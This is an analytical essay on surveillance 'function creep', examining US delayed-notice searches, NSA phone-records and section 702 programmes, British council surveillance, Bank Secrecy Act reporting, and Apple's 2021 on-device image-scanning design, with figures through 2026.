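Terrorists are the closest real equivalent of an attacker who works in secret and does not fear punishment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States gave its police and intelligence agencies new powers to find them. Three of these powers have a long public record: secret searches of property, bulk collection of phone records, and interception of foreigners' messages. Critics often also cite British local councils' use of surveillance to investigate petty offences, although the law that allowed it dates from 2000.

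### An earlier reversal

Congress had already dealt with one surveillance programme that expanded beyond its original purpose. In 1945 the US Army persuaded the cable companies to hand over copies of international telegrams so that it could read foreign governments' messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) inherited the arrangement and in the 1960s began searching the telegrams for the names of Americans. It first searched for people who had travelled to Cuba, and later for suspected drug traffickers and opponents of the Vietnam War. The companies supplied telegrams for 30 years without a court order.

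A Senate committee under Frank Church exposed the arrangement in 1975, along with the FBI's campaigns to disrupt political groups and the CIA's opening of private letters. Substantial reforms followed. In 1976 the attorney general limited the FBI's domestic security investigations to cases with specific evidence. The number of open investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. In 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required the agencies to get a warrant from a special court for most intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

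That last rule held for about 23 years, until President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the court in October 2001. The court survived, and its opinions are now among the best evidence of what went wrong afterwards.

### Delayed-notice searches

Police who search a house with a warrant normally have to tell the owner at the time. Section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, lets a judge allow them to wait. The judge must have reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could endanger somebody, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The police still need probable cause for the warrant.

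The Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) describes a drug investigation in which agents followed a car carrying ecstasy from the Canadian border until the driver stopped at a restaurant. One agent drove the car away with a duplicate key, while others scattered broken glass in the parking space to suggest a theft. They found 30,000 tablets, and the gang carried on unaware until police arrested more than 130 people later that month.

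Such searches were rare at first. The Department of Justice (2005) counted 47 in the first 17 months and 108 in the next 22, less than 0.2 per cent of all search warrants. The totals then rose steeply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found 3,970 requests in the 2010 fiscal year and 11,129 in 2013. Of the 2013 requests, 9,401 (about 84 per cent) concerned narcotics and 51 (about 0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism.

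The later totals are not directly comparable with the early ones because they appear to include requests to extend the delay on existing warrants. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) reports that courts granted only 2,379 new warrants in 2010. The first 47 searches amount to about 33 a year. Excluding extensions, the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests, roughly 500 times as many, of which judges refused 73. Drug cases made up 72 per cent of the warrants, fraud 6 per cent and weapons 5 per cent.

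| Fiscal year | New warrants requested | Extensions requested | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,606 | 4,577 | 10,183 | Witmer-Rich |
| 2019 | 18,106 | 11,923 | 30,029 | U.S. Courts |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 11,638 | 31,116 | U.S. Courts |
| 2022 | 18,229 | 10,180 | 28,409 | U.S. Courts |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 9,328 | 26,315 | U.S. Courts |

It is much less clear that secret searches of homes have grown nearly as fast. Witmer-Rich thinks the figures probably also include covert tracking of cars and phones and covert collection of emails. Police used to do some of this without a warrant. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a GPS tracker to a car is a search, and in 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history. Telling a phone's owner in advance would undermine the tracking, so these warrants usually allow delayed notice. Part of the increase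 may therefore reflect tighter control by judges.

The local figures are another reason for caution. In 2019 the federal courts in eastern Michigan reported 909 warrants and 3,326 extensions, while those in southern New York reported 1,874 warrants and 54 extensions. Differences that large suggest prosecutors in the two places use the power differently, or the courts count it differently. Congress introduced the annual count so that the public could judge whether the power was still justified, but the count does not show how often agents secretly enter a house.

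### A broad law with a narrow defence

Section 213 covered every federal crime from the start, although it is often cited as an example of function creep. Several members of Congress complained about this before the vote. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center, asked, "What does that have to do with terrorism?" Bobby Scott said that a bill limited to terrorism could have passed weeks earlier. The ACLU's *How USA Patriot Act Expands Law Enforcement Sneak and Peek Warrants* warned that police could use the power in any criminal case.

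The government's public defence still focused on terrorism. When the House of Representatives voted in 2003 to cut off funding for these warrants, the Department of Justice (2003) replied that this would have "a devastating effect" on efforts to prevent terrorism. Its letter gave the hypothetical example of agents secretly searching the hotel room of a hijacker like Mohamed Atta. It also mentioned other serious crimes, and one of its three real examples involved a drug gang. A year later, the department said openly in a longer paper that the warrants had been particularly useful against drug conspiracies.

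Section 213 allowed drug searches from the first day, and the department published examples of them, so it does not fit Koops's idea of creep as an unacknowledged change. A better criticism is that an exceptional measure became routine. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, said that police should use it only "when it really, really matters", which is hard to reconcile with 17,000 requests a year. But the statistics are so muddled that even this is difficult to prove for searches of homes.

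Congress forced a review of many of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions by setting them to expire at the end of 2005. It set no expiry date for section 213, because the department maintained that the section only codified what courts already allowed. Witmer-Rich disputes this, pointing out that appeals courts had set competing standards and Congress chose one of the looser ones. Anyone drafting a law to control a single technology can expect prosecutors to use its powers for everything the text permits, whatever ministers said when they proposed it.

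### Collecting the phone records of most Americans

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that nearly all the call records of certain phone companies were relevant, because analysts needed the whole set to find the few connections that mattered. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes a programme that covered the calls of most Americans, under orders that the court renewed about every 90 days. The companies gave the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said, and the NSA kept the records for five years.

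An NSA analyst could search the phone records only by starting from a number reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. The search then covered that number's contacts, their contacts, and one further step. If each phone has 75 contacts that nobody else in the chain shares, the third step alone reaches 75^3, or 421,875 phones. The NSA used about 300 starting numbers in 2012. Real contacts overlap heavily, so the searches reached far fewer than 300 times as many people, but this seemingly narrow rule still exposed a great many people who had no connection with terrorism.

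The NSA's bulk collection of phone records is a much better example of creep than section 213. The government and the court secretly interpreted the word "relevant" so broadly that it covered almost everybody's records. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said he had never intended that. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. But the permitted purpose hardly changed. The NSA was supposed to search the records only for terrorism, and no evidence has emerged that it routinely used them for drug or tax investigations.

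The NSA complied less reliably with the rule on suspicion. In early 2009 government lawyers discovered that the agency was automatically comparing each day's new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The agency had misdescribed the process to the court for almost three years. For several months after the discovery, the court made the agency seek approval for each search.

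### Whether the phone records stopped attacks

In January 2014 the oversight board voted three to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that the majority found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The board had seen classified evidence, including the government's list of successes. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent several thousand dollars to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the majority thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

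The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, replied that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test. Analysts could also use the records to establish quickly that a foreign plot had no American contacts, which let investigators concentrate on other leads. This was a real benefit, but the phone companies already kept call records for their own purposes, and investigators with a suspect's number could have requested its records, though with some delay.

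Officials often said the programme would have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers. While living in California, he telephoned a house in Yemen that the NSA was already monitoring. The agency heard the calls but did not realise they came from the United States. The majority answered that investigators could have requested the records for the Yemeni number alone. They had a specific lead and failed to follow it up, much as the Japanese police were slow to act on what they knew about Aum Shinrikyo.

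Seven years without a success rules out a large benefit but not a small one. If the programme would have stopped one attack a year on average, the chance of its stopping none in seven years would be less than 0.1 per cent. If it would have stopped one every ten years, that chance would be about 50 per cent, and a defender could reasonably say that preventing one attack on the scale of 2001 justified collecting phone records for a decade. The data was also incomplete. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the NSA was receiving less than 30 per cent of Americans' call records, because it had failed to keep up with mobile phones. The board's finding is therefore good evidence against that programme but much weaker evidence about what a complete one could achieve.

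British evidence is more favourable to bulk collection. The *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), by David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined whether other methods could have worked as well. His team of experts studied 60 detailed cases from the intelligence agencies and questioned 85 officials, according to the legal website Just Security. They found a proven operational case for three of the four powers they examined, including bulk collection of phone records. The result may differ from the American one partly because of how much the agencies used the data. MI5, the British domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to search such records in 2015.

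Anderson's evidence came almost entirely from people who wanted to keep the powers, although his team was independent and could test what they said. More importantly, the usefulness of bulk records does not prove the detection claim, because analysts still need another source for the first suspicious number, such as an informer, a foreign agency or a captured phone.

Several well-known attackers had already come to the authorities' attention. The FBI interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011 after a warning from Russia, and he helped bomb the Boston Marathon in 2013. MI5 had opened and closed a file on Salman Abedi before he killed 22 people in Manchester in 2017. Norway's security service had Anders Breivik's name on a list of a Polish chemical dealer's customers months before he killed 77 people in 2011. More data about everyone else would not obviously have helped officers choose among the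 names they had. But these cases are all failures, so they exclude anyone whom bulk data helped to stop early. Successes are also much more likely to remain secret.

Congress ended the bulk programme in June 2015, a few weeks after a federal appeals court ruled it unlawful. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of an approved number. This narrower system also did badly. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had collected under the system since 2015, because companies had sent it records it had no right to hold, and it shut the system down soon afterwards. The system had cost about 100 million dollars over four years and had given the FBI new information twice. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

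### Section 702 and the search for Americans' messages

Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets the government collect the content of communications from American companies by targeting people outside the United States who are not American citizens or residents. The FISA court approves the general rules once a year but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official estimates in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

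The US government defines this as targeted collection because each search starts with a particular phone number or email address, but it is closer to bulk collection under the National Research Council's definition. In 2014 the Washington Post examined a large sample of conversations the NSA had intercepted, mostly under section 702, and found that nine in ten account holders were not targets. These people, many of them Americans, had written to a target or merely used the same chat room as one.

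The section 702 programme has been more effective against terrorism than the collection of phone records. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email address when someone in the United States wrote to it urgently asking for advice about making explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and arrested him before he could attack. The oversight board, which had strongly criticised section 215, concluded that section 702 was valuable. Zazi's case counts against the detection claim, since the agencies found an unknown plotter inside the country by watching a known suspect abroad.

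Most of the controversy concerns how the data is used after it is collected. The FBI can search part of the stored data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Its software once included section 702 data in agents' ordinary searches unless they opted out. Officials counted almost three million searches for Americans' data in 2021, more than half of them connected with one investigation into foreign hacking.

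A court opinion that the government published in 2023 listed more than 278,000 improper searches. Agents had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, as well as people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, and the Justice Department found adequate grounds for only eight of the search terms. The government had collected the messages to learn about foreigners, but their use drifted, and agents searched them to check on Americans involved in domestic politics.

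The FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to search the data, and it required lawyers to approve large batches. Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024 and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. There were 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) puts the number at 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Searches rose 34 per cent to 7,413 in 2025, though the intelligence director's office said they had "slightly increased". They were still 94 per cent below the 2022 level.

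The same 2024 law also added the international trade in fentanyl and similar drugs to the subjects on which the agencies may gather foreign intelligence, let officials search the data when vetting foreigners who want to enter the United States, and required more kinds of company to cooperate. Section 702 had never been limited to terrorism, but drugs had again become an official purpose of a power that its supporters defended mainly by citing terrorist plots. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House, 212 to 212.

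### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had given section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the programme regularly. In June 2026 Congress missed the deadline to renew it. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate on 5 June. ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reports that a short extension then failed in the House. Privacy was only one of the reasons for the opposition. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reports that an uproar over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence threatened support for the bill.

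The authority lapsed on 12 June, and McKinney (2026) celebrated on behalf of EFF in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*. But the lapse did not stop the collection, because the FISA court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets the agencies continue until that approval runs out. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies still have to hand over the data, although some members of Congress feared that a company might refuse and go to court. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that wants stronger privacy rules, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

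In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay put lives at risk. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from section 702. That figure shows how much the agencies use the programme, but not how much of the information they could have obtained another way. More than 25 civil society groups opposed attaching an extension to the annual defence bill and asked for a warrant requirement. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and that reform is overdue. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

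An expiry date gave opponents bargaining power that they never had over section 213, and the 2024 restrictions came out of an earlier renewal. But collection can legally continue for months after expiry, so members who miss the deadline face no immediate consequences, which considerably weakens the opponents' position.

### British councils and the school place

In 2008 officials from Poole Borough Council in England secretly watched a family for about three weeks. They wrongly suspected the parents of lying about where they lived to get a child into a popular school. The council used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which newspapers often called an anti-terrorism law. Other councils were using it against people who dropped litter or let their dogs foul the pavement.

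The label was misleading, because Parliament passed the Act before September 2001 and its grounds for covert surveillance included preventing ordinary crime and disorder. As with section 213, the text itself permitted the wide use. The Act also placed rules on covert surveillance that councils had previously carried out with little legal control. Without it, some of the operations that shocked the public might still have happened, but with no records for journalists to find.

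The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 council operations in two years, across 372 councils. That is about one operation per council per month, too few to be called mass surveillance, and many concerned benefit fraud, illegal dumping of waste or dishonest traders. The Poole case was still a clear abuse. In 2010 a tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful because it was neither necessary nor proportionate and served no proper purpose under the Act.

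Parliament then narrowed the power. Since November 2012 a council in England has needed a magistrate's approval to watch somebody covertly, and the suspected offence must carry a possible prison sentence of at least six months, with exceptions mainly for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. Littering and dog fouling carry only fines, so councils can no longer use the Act for them. Councils' use of covert surveillance fell sharply. The threshold is a simple protection because it is set in statute, so an official can't easily argue that dog fouling is serious enough to qualify.

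### What the defenders can claim

Defenders of these powers have a respectable case. Most of the wider uses were lawful, and some were valuable. A family who lost somebody to drugs might not see why police should reserve their best methods for terrorists. Judges authorised each section 213 search. The worst abuses under section 702 came to light because the Justice Department audited the FBI and reported to the court. Parliament restricted the councils, Congress ended the phone records programme, and the FBI now makes far fewer searches for Americans' data.

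The weak point is that correction was slow. Bulk collection of phone records ran for almost 12 years before the public learned of it, and it was revealed only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, broke the law. Congress had created an independent board to oversee this kind of programme, but the board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. Its first chairman took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the first article based on Snowden's documents. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to act.

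The drift claim is therefore partly right about counterterrorism. Agencies stretched section 215 in secret and misused section 702 data on a large scale, whereas section 213 and the British Act were broad laws that the public mistook for narrow ones. But powers also shrank in the 1970s, in 2012, in 2015 and again after 2021, usually when outsiders could see specific abuses and the legislature had an occasion to act. The Poole school-place case led to a change in British law within four years, partly because it was easy to understand what the council had done.

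## Bank reporting: watching every account for a few crimes

American banks were openly monitoring their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 long before the NSA began secretly collecting Americans' phone records. Despite its name, the Act requires banks to keep records about their customers and report some transactions to the government. Its supporters were mainly worried about organised crime and about tax evaders with secret foreign accounts. About 96 per cent of American households now have a bank account, so a law aimed at a fairly small number of criminals affects nearly everybody.

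Banks are a chokepoint because a large illegal income is hard to spend without using one. But monitoring a chokepoint is targeted only if few people have to use it, and banks serve the whole population. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, by contrast, serve a small profession.

### What banks report and what they keep

A bank must identify each customer before opening an account, normally by name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number. It then watches the account, usually with software that looks for unusual patterns. If someone pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if the reason is innocent.

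Banks use their own judgement when they file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a bank must file a report on transactions of 5,000 dollars or more if it suspects a crime. It must also file if a transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, so the customer cannot clear up a misunderstanding.

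| Report | What triggers it | Number in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transaction | More than $10,000 in cash in a day at a bank, casino or similar business | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity | The institution's suspicion, for banks usually from $5,000 | 4.8 million |
| Foreign accounts | Accounts abroad worth more than $10,000 in total | 1.8 million |
| Cash payment to another business | More than $10,000 for goods or services | 420,400 |
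| Cash carried or sent across the border | More than $10,000 | 132,400 |

These reports contain a small part of what banks know. Records of salaries, card payments and ordinary transfers stay in the bank's own files unless investigators ask for them, usually with a subpoena. Investigators can also send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN asks banks whether those people hold accounts. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects to almost 14,000 institutions, which sent back 64,259 matches, about nine per suspect. The banks searched their own records and told the government nothing about their other customers. This is a simple form of structured transparency, but it works only because banks already hold identified records on all their customers.

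The reports that banks do file have much less protection. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search FinCEN's database without a warrant, and some federal agencies can also search the data through their own systems. Together they made 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, or about 175,000 a day.

### The Supreme Court's approval

The Supreme Court accepted the system in two cases. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld the record-keeping and reporting rules by six votes to three. It did not decide whether cash reports violated customers' privacy, because no depositor in the case claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

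In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against a man prosecuted over an unlicensed whiskey still. It held that his cheques and deposit slips were the bank's business records, and that the Constitution did not protect information he had chosen to give the bank. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that often requires investigators to notify customers when they seek bank records, but the law exempted the reports that banks have to file. The Court has since protected phone location history without overruling *Miller*.

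### More crimes and more businesses

The 1970 Act was already broad. The U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2000) describes the records as useful in "criminal, tax, and regulatory investigations". Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, largely as part of its campaign against the drug trade, and authorised suspicious activity reports in 1992. The Patriot Act added intelligence work "to protect against international terrorism" to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose*. The current clause omits the word "international" and adds risk assessments and fraud. In 2021 FinCEN published national priorities that included corruption, cybercrime, human trafficking and the financing of weapons proliferation.

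The duty to report has also spread to other businesses. Casinos, money transmitters, loan companies, credit card operators and dealers in precious metals have duties under the Act, and investment advisers are due to follow in 2028, according to FinCEN. A rule briefly extended reporting to some home sales without a mortgage, but it had recently been struck down, according to a letter from the Congressional Real Estate Caucus (2026).

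Warren Davidson, who chairs a House subcommittee on illicit finance, argued at a hearing that the Act had expanded far beyond its original purpose (FindKnowDo's *HFS Subcommittee Reviews FinCEN Operations and Oversight*). He is right that it now covers more businesses and collects more information. It is harder to say that its purpose has changed, because "criminal" investigations included drug and terrorism cases from the start, much as section 213 allowed secret searches for any federal crime. Congress also expanded the Act publicly. The threshold for cash reports is a better example of creep, because coverage grew without anyone changing the rule.

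### How inflation widened the net

The Treasury set the 10,000 dollar threshold in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Critics often date the threshold to 1970, but the Act did not set a figure. GAO calculates that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about 72,880 dollars. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that 10,000 dollars in 1970 is worth around 86,000 now. Prices rose by almost 8 per cent between 1970 and 1972, so on Cato's figure the 1972 threshold is equivalent to about 80,000 dollars today. In real terms, the threshold has fallen to an eighth of its original level, or about 1,250 dollars in 1972 prices.

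Cash reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. GAO found that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have reduced filings by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. If the same was true in 2025, banks and other businesses filed more than 19 million reports that year only because the threshold had stayed the same.

Those reports cover fewer people than the total suggests. The American Bankers Association says banks file one for every 16 Americans, but about 60 per cent of cash reports involve a business, and the same shops, restaurants and petrol stations appear repeatedly. Most account holders probably never trigger a cash report, but their banks still monitor them.

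This is close to function creep as Koops defines it. Rising prices caused the extension that Powell had worried about, so opponents had no new regulation to challenge. FinCEN did consider the threshold in studies in 2004 and 2019, but left it unchanged both times.

The threshold also affects people who stay below it. Splitting a deposit to avoid a cash report is a federal crime even if the money is lawful, and banks must report customers who seem to be doing it. Bank staff told GAO that some customers who dislike giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. In 2023 FinCEN received more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports of splitting that involved transactions below the threshold. Many of these customers may have had something to hide, but someone who only wants privacy can become the subject of a more damaging report than the one they were avoiding.

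### How much the reports are used

The strongest evidence for the system comes from tax investigators. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6 per cent of the investigations its criminal division opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one report on the main subject, and 11.7 per cent began with a report. FinCEN says reports were linked to 47.6 per cent of active investigations in the FBI's organised crime and drug programme, and 15.1 per cent of those in its international terrorism programme.

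The figure of 11.7 per cent is more informative than 88.6. Tax investigators search the database in 94 per cent of their cases, and people under investigation for financial crimes tend to handle a lot of money, so a matching report may add little to what investigators already know. A report that started a case clearly contributed to it. But of the cases that began with a report, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report and only 9.2 per cent with a cash report. Cash reports therefore started about 1 per cent of the division's investigations (9.2 per cent of 11.7 per cent). Between 2020 and 2022 they started about 35 a year, or roughly one for every half a million cash reports filed.

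Critics usually cite a different GAO figure, that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open or download about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure leaves out agencies' use of their own copies of the data, and an investigator can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it. More importantly, investigators use the reports as an index. Nobody can know in advance which reports will matter, so a low rate of use does not prove that the rest are useless.

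The office's survey of agencies with direct access is better evidence. An estimated 91 per cent considered cash reports important to their work, and 76 per cent thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. The agencies get the data free, so their wish to keep it is unsurprising. But 90 per cent could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

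Terrorism, which Congress emphasised in 2001, accounts for very few suspicious activity reports. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, puts its share at 0.013 per cent and that of human trafficking at 0.04 per cent, or about 600 and 1,900 reports in a year with 4.8 million. These crimes are rare, so low numbers are not a failure in themselves, but a bank can rarely recognise a terrorist from an account. The September 2001 plot cost between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars, much of which passed through American banks. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had reported any of the hijackers before the attacks, and that the transactions had given banks no good reason to.

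Nobody knows how much crime the whole system prevents. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seize probably about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out deterrence, which could be considerable, since a drug dealer who can't safely use a bank has to pay launderers or store banknotes. GAO found that, after more than 50 years of bank reporting, FinCEN had no performance measures for cash reports and only about 13 per cent of agencies tracked how they used the reports.

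Bank reporting therefore supports the detection claim less than the system's size suggests. Money laundering looks much like ordinary business, and suspicious activity reports start some cases that investigators might otherwise have missed. But banks monitor nearly everyone and still miss most money laundering. FinCEN has accepted that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, as Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* notes. Missing some cases is tolerable for tax fraud but would not be for the release of a deadly pathogen.

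### Retreat and expansion in 2025 and 2026

The government recently abandoned one kind of reporting almost completely. A law passed in 2021 required most small companies, starting in 2024, to tell FinCEN who really owned them, because criminals often hide money behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies and American owners, which removed more than 99 per cent of the entities that had to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). The U.S. Treasury announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it had already collected on Americans (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

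Governments rarely delete a database of this kind, and the decision shows that financial monitoring can shrink. But the registry may have been the wrong part to cut. GAO warned that the exemption could let the risks from shell companies persist, and the Treasury rejected its recommendation to address the gap. The registry burdened millions of honest owners, but hidden ownership is a much more specific sign of financial crime than a restaurant's cash takings, which banks still report.

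The 10,000 dollar threshold has not changed, although few people in Congress defend it. A Senate bill would raise it to 30,000 dollars and adjust it for inflation every five years (Office of Senator Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025), and a House bill contains the same figure. Members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director about the threshold in July 2026 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that higher thresholds were under consideration, perhaps depending on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A 30,000 dollar threshold would eliminate more than 65 per cent of cash reports, but it would still be less than half the 1972 level in real terms.

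Near the Mexican border, the government has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transfer and currency exchange businesses in seven counties of California and Texas to report cash transactions above 200 dollars, about 25 dollars in 1972 money. It later raised the figure to 1,000 dollars. Businesses sued, and courts in both states blocked enforcement. An appeals court upheld the California ruling by two votes to one, according to the Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026). The judges objected that FinCEN had not consulted the public or considered the cost to the businesses, but did not decide whether the order was an unreasonable search. That September, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) described an order covering cash transactions from 1,000 dollars in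 parts of Texas and New Mexico.

### Whether banks restrain the state or extend its reach

Leaving the monitoring to banks has a large advantage for privacy, because the government receives millions of reports a year but not the records of the billions of ordinary payments that banks monitor. A future government that wanted every citizen's spending history would have to demand it from thousands of companies, some of which might challenge the demand in court.

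However, the state could hardly afford to watch every account itself, and the courts might not let it try. Banks do the work at their own expense, and they have an incentive to report too much. Suppose a suspicious activity report costs a bank 100 dollars to prepare, and each punished failure to report costs it a million. Filing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of punishment for not filing exceeds one in 10,000. The bank does not weigh the possible harm to an innocent customer, because the customer never learns of the report and the law protects the bank from being sued over it. FinCEN imposed more than 1.3 billion dollars in penalties in fiscal 2025, almost all on TD Bank.

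Some banks also go further than the rules require. Staff at one large bank told GAO that the bank identifies anyone making a cash transaction of $500 or more, in case several add up to $10,000 in a day. Another bank's representative said many banks do this for transactions of any amount.

Banks resist new duties that cost them money, which gives the public an ally it lacks against most secret surveillance. The border businesses won in court because of the harm to themselves, without any ruling on their customers' rights. Bank lobbyists also want a higher threshold, and America's Credit Unions (2025) complained that suspicious activity reports take a long time to write and that law enforcement seldom says whether they were useful.

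A firm may object to the cost of reporting without objecting to the surveillance. When GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative would reduce their burden most, seven chose replacing cash reports with suspicious activity reports. The other six chose sending FinCEN data on every cash transaction instead of filling out the form.

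## Scanning private messages for one kind of illegal image

Banks can read every account they monitor for the government. A more private system would examine everyone's data but let nobody, including the company running it, learn more than one permitted fact. Bostrom hoped for something like this when he proposed structured transparency, and SecureDNA achieves much of it for DNA orders. The most ambitious attempt to build such a system for the general public was Apple's 2021 plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in its customers' photos.

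Some internet companies had voluntarily searched for child sexual abuse images since at least 2009, according to an open letter from children's charities, Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023). Their servers turn each uploaded picture into a short number called a perceptual hash, which changes little or not at all if somebody resizes the picture. They then compare this number with lists of hashes of confirmed abuse images. Child-protection bodies compile the lists, chiefly the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

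This method doesn't work on end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them and the company's server has nothing to compare. Client-side scanning instead makes the comparison on the user's own device, before encryption.

### Apple's design

In 2021, Apple held the encryption keys to its customers' stored photos and could have searched the photos on its servers, as other companies did. But it wanted to find the illegal images without learning anything about the other photos. Apple (2021) explained how in a security review.

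Child-protection bodies would supply the hashes. Apple would keep a hash only if at least two bodies under different governments had submitted it. Apple would then encrypt the list of hashes and build it into the phone's operating system, so the phone could use the list but not read it.

When a customer uploaded a photo to Apple's storage service, iCloud Photos, the phone would compute the hash and make the comparison in encrypted form, so the result could not be read on the phone. The phone would attach a "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy. The system would not scan any pictures for customers who switched off iCloud Photos.

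Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. The design used a technique called secret sharing. With a threshold of two, for example, the key that opens the vouchers can be represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo supplies one point on that line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. With a threshold of 30, the line becomes a curve that takes at least 30 points to determine.

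Phones would also mix in dummy vouchers, so that Apple could not count the matches in an account below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, the servers would test the low-resolution copies with a different hash. If that hash also matched, an Apple reviewer would look at the copies and, if they showed abuse, disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

### The error rate

Apple tested its hashing program, NeuralHash, on 100 million photographs that showed no abuse, and got three false matches. For safety, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times higher, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It then chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

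The 30-match threshold makes that figure plausible. Suppose a billion customers store 2,000 photos each. The rate Apple measured would produce 60,000 false matches, and a system that acted on single matches would accuse many innocent people. But hardly any customer would have two false matches, let alone 30. Even at the higher rate of one error per million photos, a customer would need almost six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

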